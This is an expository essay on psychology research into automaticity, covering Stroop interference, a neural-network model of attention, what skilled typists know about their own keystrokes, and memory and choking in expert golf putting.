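In 1886 the psychologist James McKeen Cattell found that people take longer to say "red" when they see a patch of red than when they see the word. He thought that readers have connected a word with its name so often that the process has become automatic, while for a color "we must by a voluntary effort choose the name" (quoted in MacLeod, 1991, *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*).

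Cattell showed people colors and words separately. Stroop (1935) combined them to measure how much each interfered with the other. Conflicting ink barely slowed 70 people reading color words aloud. They took 43.3 seconds to read 100 words, compared with 41.0 seconds when the words were in black. Conflicting words slowed color naming much more. A group of 100 people took 63.3 seconds to name 100 colored squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colors of 100 conflicting words, nearly half a second longer per item. Stroop added a time penalty for uncorrected errors, but MacLeod later found almost as large a difference without one.

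People usually read words faster than they name colors, but MacLeod and MacDonald, in *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect*, conclude that people process the word and the color in parallel, and that speed alone does not determine which one interferes. If the faster response always interfered with the slower one, a color with a head start should interfere with reading. In 1982 Glaser and Glaser showed people the color up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and the color still did not interfere. Dunbar and MacLeod turned the words upside down and backwards, so that people read them more slowly than they named the colors, but the words interfered as much as ever.

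If practice is what makes words hard to ignore, people who practice naming colors should eventually find colors hard to ignore too. In Stroop's third experiment, 32 people spent eight days naming the ink color of words that spelled a different color. Before this training, they took 19.4 seconds to read a card of such words. Afterwards they took 34.8 seconds on the first test but only 22.0 on the second. This brief effect may have come from a temporary habit of attending to the ink. In a later study, MacLeod had people practice naming colors for 5 or 10 days. Words then interfered less with color naming, but colors did not start to interfere with reading.

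### Learning new names for shapes

A few days of naming colors provides far less practice than years of reading. Comparing children at different stages of learning to read does not solve the problem because, as *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity* (2019) points out, children with more reading practice are usually also older. In 1988 MacLeod and Dunbar avoided both difficulties by teaching adults something new.

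They had people learn color names for four unfamiliar shapes. Someone might learn to call one of the shapes "blue". If that shape then appeared in green, she had to say "blue" when the task was to name the shape and "green" when it was to name the color. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, describe how the interference changed over 20 days:

| Practice with each shape | Did colors slow shape naming? | Did shapes slow color naming? |
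|---|---|---|
| 72 trials (day 1) | Yes | No |
| 504 trials (day 5) | Yes | Yes |
| 2,520 trials (day 20) | Little, if at all | Yes, a lot |

On the first day, people took over 100 milliseconds longer to name shapes than colors, but by the last day they named shapes slightly faster. In another of MacLeod and Dunbar's experiments, shapes and colors interfered with each other about equally after five hours of training, and still did three months later without further practice.

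Psychologists had often used interference to classify processes. If a faster process interferes with a slower one, but the slower one does not interfere with it, then the faster process is automatic and the slower one is controlled. By this test, color naming is controlled when a word is present and automatic when an unfamiliar shape is present, although the person is naming colors in both cases. This is a problem for anyone who uses the test to find unconscious processes, because color naming would have to be conscious next to the word GREEN and unconscious next to a new shape.

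Shapes and words may not be exactly comparable. Roelofs argued in 2003, as Blais and Besner note, that interference between colors and shapes is fundamentally different from interference between colors and words. One difference is that the letters of a word indicate how to say it, whereas nothing about a shape suggests the name "blue". Even so, the training study shows that practice can reverse which of two tasks interferes with the other.

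### A network with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues explain these results with an artificial neural network in which automaticity depends on the relative strength of two pathways. One pathway starts from the ink color and the other from the printed word, and both lead through intermediate units to the same possible answers, "red" and "green". Training strengthens the connections in each pathway. Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words ten times as often as on colors, so the word pathway became stronger.

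Attention works by making one pathway more responsive. An intermediate unit adds up its inputs to get a total, x, and its activation is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This curve is steep when x is near zero and almost flat when x is far below zero. Each intermediate unit has a built-in input of −4, so it normally responds weakly. The instruction to name colors adds 4 to the input of each unit in the color pathway, which brings that input back to zero and makes the unit responsive. The instruction to read does the same for the word pathway.

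After training, the word RED adds 2.63 to its intermediate unit, and red ink adds 2.20 to the corresponding unit in the color pathway. For an unattended word, x is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, which gives an activation of 0.20. The other values follow in the same way:

| Pathway | Unattended, before the stimulus | Unattended, with the stimulus | Attended, before the stimulus | Attended, with the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
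| Word | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Color | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

When the network's task is to name the ink color, the attended color determines the answer. But the word still has some effect without attention, and its connections to the answers are stronger than the color's, so a conflicting word slows the response. When the task is to read the word, the unattended color has less effect at both stages. Word reading therefore looks automatic and color naming looks controlled, even though the two pathways differ only in strength.

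Reading still depends on attention in this model. When Cohen and colleagues reduced attention to the word pathway, the network read more slowly, although an equal reduction in attention to the color pathway slowed color naming more. If attention had no effect on reading, the network could never correctly name the ink color of a conflicting word, because the stronger word pathway would always determine the response.

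To simulate the training study, Cohen and colleagues added an untrained pathway for shapes and gave it as much practice as people had received. The roles of shapes and colors reversed, as they had for people. However, the network produced too little interference in the middle of training, when shapes and colors should have interfered strongly with each other.

The network also named shapes much more slowly than people did at the start of training. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave it a second, slower route for shape naming, which represented general-purpose processing that people can set up at once for a new task. As the direct route got stronger, the network relied on it more. So the model can explain the difference between reading and color naming without two kinds of process, but it needed something like a controlled process to explain how people begin a new task. Baars might identify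 the general-purpose route with the global workspace. The model doesn't test this idea because it contains no workspace. Dehaene and colleagues later built a network that does contain one, for a similar task.

### Can a skilled reader stop reading?

The network always processes an unattended word to some extent. Many psychologists have also believed that skilled readers cannot help processing a word's meaning. Besner, Stolz and Boutilier (1997) disputed this in *The Stroop effect and the myth of automaticity*. They asked 64 students to press a key to identify the color of words such as "red" and "blue". On half the trials the whole word was in color, and on the other half only one letter was, with the rest in gray. If people cannot help reading, coloring only one letter should not change the amount of interference.

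Coloring one letter instead of the whole word reduced the slowdown from conflicting words. With the whole word in color, students were 103 milliseconds slower when the word conflicted with the color than when it matched. The difference was 72 milliseconds when only one letter was in color.

Besner and colleagues suspected that the matching trials encouraged people to read. When the word "red" appears in red, someone who ignores the color and reads the word still gives the right answer, and the experimenter cannot tell the difference. They cite evidence that conflicting words interfere more when a larger share of the trials match.

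MacLeod and MacDonald found other signs that people sometimes read the word on matching trials. Their bilingual participants were faster than usual to say "red" when they saw RED in red ink, but slower than usual when they saw ROUGE in red ink. Both words mean red, so a matching meaning was not enough to speed people up, and they gained time only when reading the word aloud would have given the correct answer.

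In their second experiment, Besner and colleagues removed the matching trials and compared conflicting words with nonwords such as "grend":

| | Whole word in color | One letter in color |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting words | 777 ms | 783 ms |
| Nonwords | 743 ms | 784 ms |
| Difference | 34 ms | −1 ms |

Coloring a single letter eliminated the interference, but it made people 41 milliseconds slower on nonwords and no faster on conflicting words. Presumably a single colored letter is harder to find, and on conflicting trials people made up the lost time because the word no longer interfered. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that finding the letter takes as long in a conflicting word as in a nonword.

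Other changes to the display also reduce the effect. In 1983 Kahneman and Chajczyk put a color word next to a patch of color. When they added a second word unrelated to color, the color word interfered only about half as much. If reading needed no limited resource, the second word should have made no difference. One explanation is that people read only one of the two words on each trial, and half the time it was the unrelated one. But when MacLeod and Bors later paired a matching word with a conflicting one, the matching word reduced the interference, which suggests that both words can have an effect on the same trial.

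In a study published in 2002, the neuroscientist Amir Raz and colleagues used hypnosis to suggest to people that the words they were about to see would be meaningless symbols in an unknown language. The Stroop effect disappeared in highly suggestible people but not in less suggestible ones. People could have avoided reading by blurring their vision, so in a later experiment Raz and colleagues used eye drops that prevent the eyes from refocusing, and the suggestion still reduced the interference.

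### What remains when the interference disappears

A color word can interfere with naming the ink color because it is one of the possible answers, because of its meaning, or for both reasons. To isolate meaning, psychologists use words such as SKY, which people associate with blue but never have to say during the task. If SKY in red ink slows people more than an unrelated word does, they have probably understood the word.

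Manwell, Roberts and Besner used this method in 2004. Words associated with a color slowed people by 28 milliseconds when all the letters were colored, but not significantly when only one was. Augustinova, Flaudias and Ferrand (2010), in *Single-letter coloring and spatial cuing*, found instead that a word's meaning still interfered when only one letter was colored. Meaning also interfered in both experiments in *First letter coloring and the Stroop effect*, although people were told to attend only to the first letter. That paper proposes that readers always activate a word's meaning but do not always use it. Similarly, Augustinova and Ferrand reported in 2012 that suggestion reduced the ordinary Stroop effect but not the interference from meaning.

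Besner's side replied in 2015 with *Automaticity revisited*. Interference from meaning was 22 milliseconds when all the letters were in color and 1 millisecond when a cue pointed to a single colored letter, each with a margin of error of 6 milliseconds. The experiment also tested for a delayed effect, because people who ignore a word can be slower to respond to something related to it on the next trial. They were 30 milliseconds slower when all the letters had been in color. When only one letter had been, they were 7 milliseconds slower, with a margin of error of 9, so there was no clear sign that they had understood the word.

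The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The psychologists Neely and Kahan pointed out that someone who attends to one letter of a word may not see the others well enough to recognize the word. *Automaticity revisited* acknowledges that its results cannot show whether people recognized the word without understanding it or failed to recognize it at all. *How Task Set and Task Switching Modulate Perceptual Processes* therefore limits the question to cases in which a reader attends to all the letters. Reading a word may be involuntary once a person attends to all of it, even if she can avoid reading it by attending to only a part.

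A word can also interfere with color naming when it is unrelated to color. People usually take longer to name the ink color of DOG than that of XXXX. Parris et al. (2023) describe one explanation, that anything readable makes people start to read, and the task of reading competes with the task of naming the color. *A genuine marker of the automaticity of reading in the stroop task* argues that this competition between the tasks is the real sign that reading is automatic, and that a conflict between particular answers only adds to it. On this view, coloring a single letter might eliminate the effect of a word's meaning even though people still start to read.

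The claim that people often start reading without intending to, even when it harms their performance, has held up well, but the evidence is against the strongest claim, that skilled readers process the meaning of every word they see regardless of what they are attending to.

### Reading without intention but with awareness

According to Besner and colleagues, nearly all accounts of the Stroop effect assume that skilled readers process the word "without consciousness or intent". These are separate claims, and the Stroop effect supports only the one about intent. People are trying to ignore the word, so if it slows them down, they are probably reading it unintentionally. But the word is in plain view, and someone who has just named its ink color can usually say what the word was. Like the billboard reader, she is conscious of the word and its meaning.

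Baars thought that when people lose awareness of the details of a practiced skill, they also lose control over them. In the Stroop task, people have lost some control over whether they read, but they remain aware of what they read. Baars could reply that the word changes from trial to trial, so it is still informative and should be conscious. An experimenter could test this by showing the same word on every trial while changing the ink color. If people stopped noticing the word but it still slowed them down, they would be carrying out a practiced process without intention or awareness. If the word also stopped slowing them down, they might have stopped reading it.

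Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, note that a skilled athlete may attend to her opponent while being fully aware that she is hitting the ball "automatically". She experiences the stroke without deliberately controlling it. They contrast this with walking a short stretch of flat, safe ground, which a person can do without being aware of it.

An action can also serve a person's goals even when the person is not aware of what triggered it. Brian Anderson (2017), in *Controlled information processing, automaticity, and the burden of proof*, cites experiments in which people were told to hold back a response when they saw a stop signal. The signal could make them hold back even when they were not aware of seeing it. They had chosen to follow the instruction, but they could not have decided to stop in response to a signal they were not aware of.

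Anderson also reviews evidence that a person's current goal can produce involuntary effects. When people are looking for something red, red objects attract their attention even in places where the target cannot appear, but objects of other colors do not. The color that attracts their attention can change from one trial to the next as they look for different colors, so an involuntary response does not always require the long practice that Shiffrin and Schneider's participants had.

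In 2006 the psychologists Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer argued that the features of automaticity are at least partly independent and that researchers should investigate each one separately. If each of the four features Bargh listed in 1994 is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and only two are fully automatic or fully controlled. In 2018 David Melnikoff and Bargh criticized the idea that all mental processes belong to one of two types, arguing that it lacks evidence and contradicts established findings.

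Individual exceptions do not rule out a tendency for the four features to occur together. To find out how strong that tendency is, psychologists would have to measure all four in a large and varied sample of processes. They would also have to measure awareness directly, because Stroop interference reveals very little about it.

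## What skilled typists know about their own typing

People who practiced Langer and Imber's letter code may have stopped counting, but typing "planet" still requires six key presses, and a computer can record the time of each one. A typist is conscious of the result, since she knows which word she wants and sees it appear, but she may not know which finger pressed the N.

### Two control loops

Gordon Logan, who proposed the instance theory, and the psychologist Matthew Crump explain this with two control loops. In the outer loop, a typist reads or thinks of the next word and checks on the screen that it was typed correctly. The inner loop turns that word into letters, keys and finger movements. The outer loop supplies only the word, so a person can type well without being able to say where any key is. *Typing expertise in a large student population* describes the theory as proposing that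 experts run the inner loop automatically, while novices depend on working memory from planning a word to striking the keys.

If the theory is right, typists should have trouble with instructions about their hands. In 2009 Logan and Crump gave skilled typists a cue before each word, telling them to type either the whole word or only the letters they would normally type with one hand. For "planet", the left-hand letters are A, E and T. The typists became much slower and made more errors when they had to type only one hand's letters.

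Because leaving out letters might be awkward for anyone, Logan and Crump ran a second experiment that used color to mark the same letters, and the typists had no such difficulty. In a third experiment, typists slowed down even when the cue gave them nothing to leave out. For example, someone who has to type only the left-hand letters of "water" presses the same five keys as usual.

Logan and Crump concluded that typists had to monitor their own keystrokes to hold back the wrong hand, and slowed down to give themselves time to do this. The typists could still follow the instruction, so they had some way of finding out which hand types a letter, though they apparently don't need to find out when typing fluently. The experiment is less informative about what they feel in their hands, because attending to their hands disrupted the fluent typing the experimenters wanted to understand.

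### Errors on the screen and errors at the keys

In 2010 Logan and Crump set the two loops against each other. Skilled typists typed single words while a program secretly altered what they saw. Sometimes the program corrected a typist's error, and sometimes it inserted an error into a word she had typed correctly. Typists usually slow down after hitting a wrong key, so the experimenters could compare what people said with what their fingers did:

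| What she typed | What the screen showed | What she tended to report | Her typing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No error | Normal |
| Error | Error | Her own error | Slower |
| Error | Correct word | No error | Slower |
| Correct word | Error | Her own error | Normal |

Typists took the blame for errors the program inserted and took credit for errors it corrected. They did this when they assessed their overall performance and, in a second experiment, when they judged each word right after typing it. In a third experiment, Logan and Crump warned typists that the program might insert or correct errors. The typists then recognized inserted errors fairly well but still tended to take credit for corrections. In all three experiments, they slowed down after real errors but not after inserted ones.

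The warning probably helped only with inserted errors because an error on the screen, unlike a correct word, gives typists a reason to ask whether they really hit the wrong key. Their success with inserted errors suggests that they had some access to their keystrokes once they were warned. Without the warning, they may have inferred what they had typed from what they saw on the screen. Similarly, a language model asked how it added two numbers can describe the schoolbook method even though it computed the answer another way.

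Researchers who compare novices with experts have trouble keeping the stimulus, the goal and the process constant. In the error study, one person types one word for one purpose, and a mismatch between her report and her finger movements appears almost at once. Years of practice or a change of method cannot explain the mismatch, because both measures come from the same few keystrokes. Her typing also slows after an error she doesn't report, so the experimenter can tell that the error affected her.

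Even so, this is not the minimal contrast Baars wanted, because the two signals differ in content as well as in whether the typist reports them. Her report depends mostly on the screen, while her slowing depends on her keystrokes.

The slowing may also have another cause. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford, in *Performance Break-down Effects Dissociate from Error Detection Effects in Typing*, point out that people performing a skilled action may already slow down before they make a mistake. A typist who is struggling with a word could therefore be slow before and after an error without detecting it. The program's insertions were unrelated to how well she was typing, so they would not coincide with these difficult moments. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, similarly found that typists took about 392 milliseconds to start a word in which they made an error,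 compared with 318 for a correct word. Slowing therefore shows that a typist detected her error only if she types more slowly after the error than just before it.

### Corrections that typists deny making

Pressing backspace and replacing a letter is clearer evidence that a typist detected an error than slowing down is. Logan thought such corrections need conscious control, because the typist has to go back to the outer loop and issue the word again. Baars likewise held that as people lose awareness of the details of a skill, they lose the ability to correct them.

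Pinet and Nozari tested whether typists ever correct themselves without knowing it. Their participants, who typed about 75 words a minute on average, heard seven- or eight-letter words and had 1.8 seconds to type each one. They could see what they typed. After each word, they said whether they had made an error. Pinet and Nozari had stressed to them that a corrected error still counted.

In the first study, 60 people used backspace in 900 words, and they said they had made no error in 173 of those words (19%). To rule out misunderstandings and slips in answering, the experimenters had a second group of 85 people type out "yes" or "no" instead of pressing a single key. Whenever someone had used backspace, the experimenters also asked whether they had tried to correct anything, even if they had just denied making an error. This group denied an error in 394 of 3,817 words with a backspace (about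 10%). In 241 of those 394 cases, they also denied trying to correct anything.

The typists could have been conscious of each correction and then forgotten it by the end of the word. Pinet and Nozari reasoned that forgotten corrections should then be most common in the middle of a word, because people remember the beginning and end of a sequence best. But the share of corrections that went unreported was highest at the first and last letters. On average, reported and unreported corrections occurred at almost exactly the same place, about five and a half letters from the end.

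This is good evidence against the kind of forgetting that affects items in a list. But a correction is a single event, and a typist hurrying to meet a deadline might lose track of it wherever it happened. Typists also claimed to have corrected 825 words in which they had never pressed backspace, so some of the denials may be ordinary misjudgments.

Despite these doubts, the results are a problem for Baars's account of monitoring. To correct a letter, a typist has to stop, delete it, type another and continue from the right place. If she can do all this and then deny it a second or two later, even when someone asks her directly, correcting an error does not require awareness that lasts long enough to report. Pinet and Nozari suggest that she could replace the wrong letter with the next most strongly activated one, without planning the word again.

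In *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, Rochet, Spieser and colleagues use muscle recordings to show that people sometimes begin a wrong response and stop it before it becomes a mistake. They argue that people can do this without being conscious of it.

### Filling in a blank keyboard

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested what typists can say about the keys when not typing. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013) describes how 100 people took a short typing test and then had 80 seconds to write the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard. They typed 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy but correctly placed only 15 of the 26 letters on average.

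Typists' accuracy depended on how the experimenters asked. It rose to 79% when typists had to locate one particular key at a time, so this easier question eliminated about half of their apparent ignorance.

In the original typing test, people could see the labels on the keys, which might have helped them. Stockner, Mazzoni and Ianì (2024), in *Exploring the Discrepancy between Explicit and Implicit Keyboard Memory*, hid the labels and still found a large gap. Their 20 participants located 46% of the letters of the Italian alphabet on a blank keyboard but scored 83% when typing paragraphs. The typing score counted words with errors, so the share of correct keystrokes was presumably higher. But the participants typed only about 25 words a minute, roughly a third as fast as Snyder's typists, so they are a poor sample of experts.

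Many of the wrong answers were also close to right. Of the 225 errors, 90 (40%) were keys near the target in the correct row. If people had chosen wrong letters at random, at most 36% of their errors would have been anywhere in that row. People therefore knew roughly where many of the keys were.

Stockner and colleagues also found that more accurate typists knew more key positions. The correlation was 0.55, but with only 20 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.80, and Snyder and colleagues had found no significant relationship. An earlier experiment by the same three researchers as the Stockner study is better evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are connected. People recalled fewer key positions when they had to tap with their hands and arms at the same time. They may normally find a key by imagining the movement, much as people count the windows in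 their house by imagining a walk through it.

### Was there ever a step to forget?

Practice can make typists lose conscious knowledge of the key positions only if they once had it. Snyder and colleagues had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently from QWERTY. Once the typists were reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, about as many as QWERTY typists could place on a blank QWERTY one. Logan concluded that typists do not consciously learn the positions in the first place.

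The typists took the test after they had become proficient, so they might have known more key positions as beginners. But a beginner who can look at the keys has little reason to memorize them. Logan recalled that typing classes in his childhood started by having students memorize the keyboard. A typist who took such a class may have forgotten key positions that a self-taught typist never learned, although the two now type equally well.

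Even expert typists may not use a general map of the keyboard to guide their fingers. Stockner and colleagues compared their participants, who scored 83% when typing paragraphs, with 20 people from the earlier experiment, who had typed single letters in random order without seeing the labels. The earlier group hit the right key only 55% of the time, though both groups were about equally good at locating keys on paper. The comparison is not exact, because the groups contained different people and the paragraphs used somewhat easier letters.

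If the difference is real, people rely heavily on the surrounding letters to find the next key. An expert typing "planet" may not look up the position of N, because the movement is part of a sequence she has learned for the word or for some of its letters. Her inability to say where N is would then be weak evidence about whether a practiced step has become unconscious, since she may have stopped looking up the position or never have done so. She does still have to make the keystroke every time.

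### Knowing where a key is and feeling a keystroke

Researchers still treat poor knowledge of the keys as a sign that typing is unconscious. For example, *Non-dominant hand contractions do not facilitate performance under pressure* takes it to imply a process "without much conscious access". That description is reasonable if it means typists cannot easily state the positions their fingers reach, but they may still experience the keystrokes.

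A typist who cannot say where R is may still feel her left index finger stretch up to type it. Another typist might have memorized a chart of the keyboard and be able to place all 26 letters, but feel nothing in particular as she types. The second typist knows more about the layout and would do better at filling in the blank keyboard, although the first experiences more of her typing.

*Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* addresses experience more directly. It reports typists' estimates of how much they attended to the text they were copying, the screen, the keyboard, their fingers, and the sensations of touch and movement. These estimates describe what people usually do, so they reveal little about any particular keystroke.

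A more direct test would stop a typist without warning just after a keystroke, with her hands and the screen hidden, and ask her to repeat the last movement. Trials on which she had hit a wrong key would be the most useful, because she could not work out the answer from the word she was trying to type. If she could repeat the wrong movement immediately but not five seconds later, she had access to it and then forgot it. If she could not repeat it immediately, she probably never had access to it. The experimenters would also have to check that she typed as fast as usual, since expecting the question might make her pay attention to her hands, as the cue did in Logan and Crump's 2009 experiment.

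## Golf putting and whether experts lack the experience or only the memory

General knowledge of how to putt is different from memory of a particular putt. In 2001 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested golfers on both by asking them how people putt in general and what they remembered of the putt they had just made. Experts knew more than novices about putting but remembered less about their own last putt.

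### What golfers remember of a putt

Novices and experienced golfers putted on an indoor green and wrote descriptions of a typical putt and of their last putt. The experts described a typical putt in more detail than the novices did, but their last putt in less detail. Beilock and Carr called this "expertise-induced amnesia". Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson write in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* that the novices listed about two more steps involving the mechanics of the putt, such as the position of the hands, than the experts did. The experts in the first experiment listed 5.6 steps on average, of which 3.6 were mechanical.

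In a second experiment, some golfers used an S-shaped, oddly weighted club that the experimenters called the "funny putter". Novices putted about as well with it as with a normal putter, since they were not used to either. Experts putted worse with it but remembered their putts in much more detail.

*When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) describes related experiments in which golfers listened for a particular word while putting. Experts with a normal putter putted as accurately as they did without listening, and they later recognized the words as well as when they had only listened. With the funny putter, listening made their putting less accurate, and they recognized fewer of the words.

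Experts can describe a putt at length, so a dislike of writing or a lack of words doesn't explain their short descriptions. But the funny putter also changes the task, so experts may be remembering new decisions about how to aim a curved club.

People who practiced alphabet arithmetic stopped counting, but a golfer still has to draw the club back and swing it. If she can't describe that movement, her account leaves out something that happened. She may, however, be unable to say how she decided where to put her hands because she made no such decision.

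### Forgetting a putt or never feeling it

Carr explains in *Choking under pressure* that he and Beilock tested memory because people should remember a performance poorly if it does not require attention. Their test was therefore designed to measure attention. To conclude that experts do not experience the stroke, one also has to assume that people experience only what they attend to.

In 1999 the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe challenged this assumption. In experiments on inattentional blindness, people concentrate on a task, such as judging which of two lines is longer, and many later deny that an unexpected shape appeared nearby. Psychologists usually conclude that these people did not see the shape. Wolfe suggested that they might have seen it but, because they weren't attending to it, forgot it before anyone asked, which he called inattentional amnesia. He also found that people who searched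 the same unchanging display hundreds of times did not search it more efficiently, which suggests that people can see something for a long time and store very little of it.

An expert golfer might likewise feel the putter swing back but store nothing of the feeling, because she is attending to the hole.

Wolfe's proposal is more plausible for brief events than for longer ones. In another 1999 experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who was in view for several seconds. If they had seen the gorilla and merely forgotten it, they should have had time to react while it was still there. A putting stroke takes only about a second, so a golfer has much less time to react to what she feels.

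Another possible explanation is that experts store a memory of each putt but can't tell it apart from the others. The golfers made at least 70 putts before they wrote about the last one, and experts have made many thousands more. Logan's theory explains forgotten gear changes in the same way. On this account, experts easily recall a putt with an S-shaped club because they have made so few like it. If similarity is the problem, they should remember the first putt of a session better than the seventieth.

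Experts would therefore remember little of an ordinary putt, and more of one made with the funny putter, under any of three explanations. They may not have felt the ordinary stroke, they may have felt it without storing it, or they may have stored it among thousands of similar strokes.

### Whether the golfers reported their thoughts

From 1980 onwards, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon worked out when verbal reports are good evidence of what people think. In their model, people can report a thought they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. The best reports come from people who say their thoughts aloud as they have them, or who recall them immediately after a task of a few seconds. Asking people to explain themselves is riskier because they have to think about more than the task, which can change how they do it, and they may fill gaps with what they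 believe they must have done.

Ericsson and Simon also held that automatic steps leave nothing in short-term memory to report. So even under the best conditions, a step missing from a person's report shows only that the person did not attend to it.

An expert putt takes about ten seconds, including the preparation, so a golfer could recall her thoughts right afterwards. Beilock and Carr instead told golfers to imagine that a friend had just walked in, and to describe their last putt so that the friend could make the same one. Arsal and colleagues object that this asks golfers for instructions. They quote an expert who wrote that he looked at the target, placed the putter behind the ball, took it back and swung, which is almost what an onlooker could have written.

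They also suspect that the golfers drew on their general knowledge of golf. But the experts had more of this knowledge than the novices, so it should have made the experts' descriptions longer. The imaginary friend is a bigger problem, because an expert may assume that her friend knows how to hold a normal putter but needs to be told how to hold an S-shaped one. Experts could then have written less about putting with the normal putter than with the S-shaped one, even if they remembered both putts equally well.

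Arsal and colleagues had 52 golfers think aloud while putting. The 26 more-skilled golfers had an average handicap of about 4, meaning they typically took about four strokes more per round than an expert standard. The less-skilled golfers' average handicap was about 23. The putts were one or two meters long, and each golfer took two in a row from each spot.

| Thoughts per putt | More skilled | Less skilled |
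|---|---|---|
| All thoughts about the task | 5.97 | 4.08 |
| Strategy, such as distance and line | 1.47 | 0.67 |

The more-skilled golfers voiced more thoughts than the less-skilled golfers, and the difference was larger on long putts. They also voiced more on the first putt from a new spot than on the second, but the less-skilled golfers did not. Thinking aloud made putts take about four and a half seconds longer, but golfers holed about as many as they did without it. Skilled golfers can evidently think a good deal around a putt without doing worse.

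Both groups mentioned mechanics less than once per putt, and the groups did not differ significantly. This doesn't refute Beilock and Carr's finding about mechanics, because the less-skilled golfers had played for nearly six years and were not novices. The golfers' reports also don't show what they felt during the stroke. They spoke from the moment they picked up the ball, so most of the time they were preparing, and nobody can describe a one-second movement in detail while making it.

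### When attending to a skill makes it worse

Beilock and Carr's explanation also predicts that experts should do worse when they attend to the details of a movement. Beilock and colleagues tested this with 21 experienced golfers, who tried to stop the ball on a target. In one condition they listened for a particular tone, and in another they said "stop" when the club finished its swing. On average, the ball stopped 13.7 centimeters from the target when they listened for the tone and 19.4 centimeters from it when they monitored the club. In practice putts without a second task, it had stopped 15.1 centimeters away.

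The golfers' attention may not have caused all of this difference. The club finishes its swing after the ball has left, so the golfers were monitoring something that could no longer affect the putt. They also had to time a word to their own movement on every putt, whereas the tones were unrelated to the swing, so coordinating the word with the stroke may have caused some of the difficulty.

A second experiment largely avoided this problem. Ten experienced and ten novice soccer players dribbled a ball around cones, using one foot at a time. In one condition, a tone sounded at an unpredictable moment, and they had to say which side of the foot had last touched the ball. In the other, they listened for a particular word.

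| Seconds to finish the course | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

All the players were right-footed. Attending to the foot slowed experienced players by about a fifth when they used their right foot but helped when they used their left. The novices improved in both conditions after the practice runs, so some of their gain was probably due to practice. But they were faster when attending to the foot than when listening for a word. Gray (2011), a review, reports that in other experiments too, experts generally do worse when they attend to the movement, and less skilled people do worse when they attend to something else.

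These experimenters chose what the players had to attend to. Arsal and colleagues describe a 2011 study by the psychologists John Toner and Aidan Moran in which expert golfers chose which flaw in their technique to correct, and putted as well as before. Attending to a movement may harm experts' performance mainly when they attend to something they would not normally check.

The same dispute arises over choking under pressure, which *When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) defines as doing worse than expected for one's level of skill. Air & Space's *The Science of Choking Under Pressure* reports that expert golfers were about 20% less accurate on putts of three to five feet when Beilock offered them money and brought in an audience. According to the explicit monitoring theory, pressure makes people attend to steps they normally carry out without attention. According to the rival distraction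 theory, described in *Choking Under Pressure*, an essay on a philosophy site, worry takes attention away from the task. If that is right, choking is evidence that experts need to attend to what they are doing.

Beilock and Carr divided 54 novices into three groups to learn putting. One group practiced normally, and another practiced while listening for words. The third was filmed and, Scientific American reported, told that a golf professional would critique them. According to Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure*, only the filmed group later putted as well under pressure as without it. This favors explicit monitoring, because if distraction made people putt worse under pressure, practicing with distraction should have helped. However, the filmed group may simply have got used to putting while anxious about being judged.

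In the same series of experiments, pressure did not harm practiced alphabet arithmetic. The monitoring theory can explain this, since people who remember the answers have no steps to monitor. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) concluded that each theory is right about a different kind of pressure. Rewards for doing well mostly distract people, while an audience or a camera makes them monitor what they are doing.

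These results matter less for Baars's claim than they seem to, because they are about how attention affects performance. A golfer might feel every stroke without attending to it, and putt badly only when pressure makes her analyze the feeling.

### Philosophers on awareness in expert action

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that experts at their best act without thinking about what they do. With his brother Stuart, he described a beginner as following rules and an expert as simply seeing what the situation calls for. He called this absorbed coping. His example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who could make difficult throws at speed but missed easy ones when he had time to think. The Dreyfus brothers also had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read out at one a second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master.

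Dreyfus thought that experts, unlike machines, sense when something is slightly wrong and adjust to it. But his examples show only that some thinking does harm, or that an expert can manage without thinking for a few seconds. Nobody recorded what Knoblauch was thinking when his throws were good. Arsal and colleagues make the same complaint about the laboratory experiments, none of which compared golfers' thoughts under the special instructions with their thoughts during normal putting.

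Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues that experts often think about what they are doing and perform better as a result. O'Grady (2016), reviewing Montero's *Thought in Action*, contrasts this with the choreographer George Balanchine's advice to a dancer: "Don't think, dear; just do." Montero's main reason is that experts keep trying to improve, which they can't do without noticing what went wrong. She could also argue that the golf experiments gave experts little to think about. *Thought Processes During Golf Putting* points out that Beilock's greens had none of the slopes and differences in grass that golfers normally judge.

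The main weakness of the evidence for Montero's view is that much of it comes from what experts say about themselves. A dancer who spends the morning correcting the angle of her foot may wrongly believe that she thought about it on stage that evening. Typists sincerely took credit for corrections that a computer had made. Thinking aloud avoids some of this problem, but the golfers who did it talked mostly about things other than their movements.

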